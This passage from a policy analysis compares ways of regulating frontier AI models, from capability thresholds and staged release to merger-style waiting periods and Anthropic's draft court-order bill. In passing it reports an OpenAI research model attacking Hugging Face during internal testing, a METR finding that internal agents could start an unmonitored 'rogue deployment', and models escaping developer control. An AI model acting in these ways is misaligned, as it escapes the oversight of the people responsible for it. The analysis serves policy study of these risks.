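A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored higher. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) adds that companies split text into different units and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. He still finds the measure useful, and quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who calls it a natural basis for limits.

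The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations has a similar weakness. When lawmakers drafted the Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of the computing power used to develop a model, according to the research institute Epoch AI, but developers now also improve models in ways that a count of operations can miss. This weakness matters less under the Act, because crossing the threshold triggers duties rather than a ban, and because the Commission can designate models below it.

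A limit on ability also differs from the nuclear safety benchmark for core damage, which sets how much risk is acceptable. An authority could at most use perplexity to decide when to ask for evidence of safety, and would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Who has to prove what

Evidence about a new model will often be inconclusive, and the result then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Lawmakers have several options between requiring a full licence and imposing a penalty later.

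| Design | Burden of proof | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for training, internal use and release | The company must show that the next step is safe enough | The company has to wait |
| Staged release | The company must show that it can safely move to the next stage | The model stays at its current stage |
| Notification and a waiting period | The authority must show that the release should not go ahead | The company can release the model when the period ends |
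| Court order | The government must prove an imminent danger | The company can release the model at once |

### Approval before training and internal use

A licence that covers only release would not have applied to the research model behind most of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Other companies face this risk too. In the first half of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report March* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

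OpenAI already has internal checks that an authority could build on. It requires a review when a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Before wider use inside the company, its Astra model had to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as people intend (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). An authority could require the same evidence and make the decision itself.

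OpenAI's legal commitments are narrower than these internal checks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for EU and Californian law, applies to models it has released, but applies to internal use only in some cases, when the risk comes from models getting around human oversight. In its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public bodies that evaluate models before deployment. If deployment means release to the public, those evaluations would come too late to prevent an attack during internal testing.

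Approval before training would rely on different evidence, because there is no finished model to test. The authority could inspect the company's security and its plans for containing the model, and ask for forecasts of the model's abilities. It could also require a second review partway through training. The company would have to justify going ahead at each review, so an understaffed authority could delay research as well as products. A law could reduce these delays by covering only the largest training runs.

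### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release resembles the phases of a drug trial. A company might first offer a model to selected researchers, then to paying customers, and publish the weights only at the end, if at all. At each stage the company would show what users had done with the model and how well the safeguards had worked.

But even a first stage without serious misuse leaves a lot of uncertainty. Statisticians use a rule of thumb: if a harm has not occurred in *n* trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. If 10,000 people use a model for a month and none misuses it seriously, up to 3 in 10,000 users might still do so in a typical month. Among a million users, that would be 300 people. The first users are also likely to be more trustworthy than later ones, particularly if the company picked them.

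Lawmakers would have to decide what happens when the authority misses a deadline between stages. If silence means approval, each stage goes ahead unless the authority vetoes it in time. Silence could sensibly count as approval for a modest increase in users, which the company can reverse, but not for publishing the weights.

### Notification and a waiting period

The EU already uses a waiting period for large mergers. The companies must notify the Commission and may not complete the deal while it investigates. The Commission normally has 25 working days for a first review. If it has serious doubts, it can open a second review, which normally takes another 90 working days. If it misses the deadline, the merger counts as approved. The Commission can pause the deadline if the companies fail to supply information, so they can't get approval by withholding it.

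Applied to AI, this system would fix a weakness in the Code of Practice, under which a company can hand over its Model Report on the day of release. The first review would last 25 working days, or five weeks. The evaluation in the earlier example takes just as long, so the AI Office would still have to prepare its tests during training.

A company that broke the waiting rule would be easy to catch, since a model's release is public. Under merger law, the maximum fine for breaking the waiting rule is 10% of turnover. For the company with a turnover of €30 billion, that would be €3 billion, more than three times the AI Act's maximum.

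The standard of proof for mergers would not suit catastrophes, though. To block a merger, the Commission has to show that serious harm to competition is more likely than not. Under that standard, an authority could not block a model with a 1% chance of causing a pandemic. An AI law would have to let the authority block a release if the risk exceeded a stated level, or if the company's evidence had a serious gap. Allowing it to block a release over a gap in the evidence would put much of the burden of proof back on the company, so the system would be close to licensing, with a deadline for the authority's decision.

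### A court order on proof of imminent danger

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in the US Congress that proposed a much weaker arrangement. Under the draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

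The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order and prove its case. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

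Independent evaluators would check the companies and report imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set standards for evaluators and license them.

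Anthropic's draft has an advantage for people who fear political interference. An official would have to convince a judge before acting, which wasn't the case with June's export restrictions. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

The requirement that danger be "imminent" would be the biggest obstacle to preventing irreversible harm. A test might show that a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen without showing that anyone is about to make one. If the company planned to publish the weights the next day, a judge might find that the danger was serious but not yet imminent. By the time the police had found someone using the model to make a pathogen, a court order could not recall copies that had already been downloaded. The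 EU's interim measures also require urgency and some evidence of a breach, but the Commission can act first and defend its order in court afterwards.
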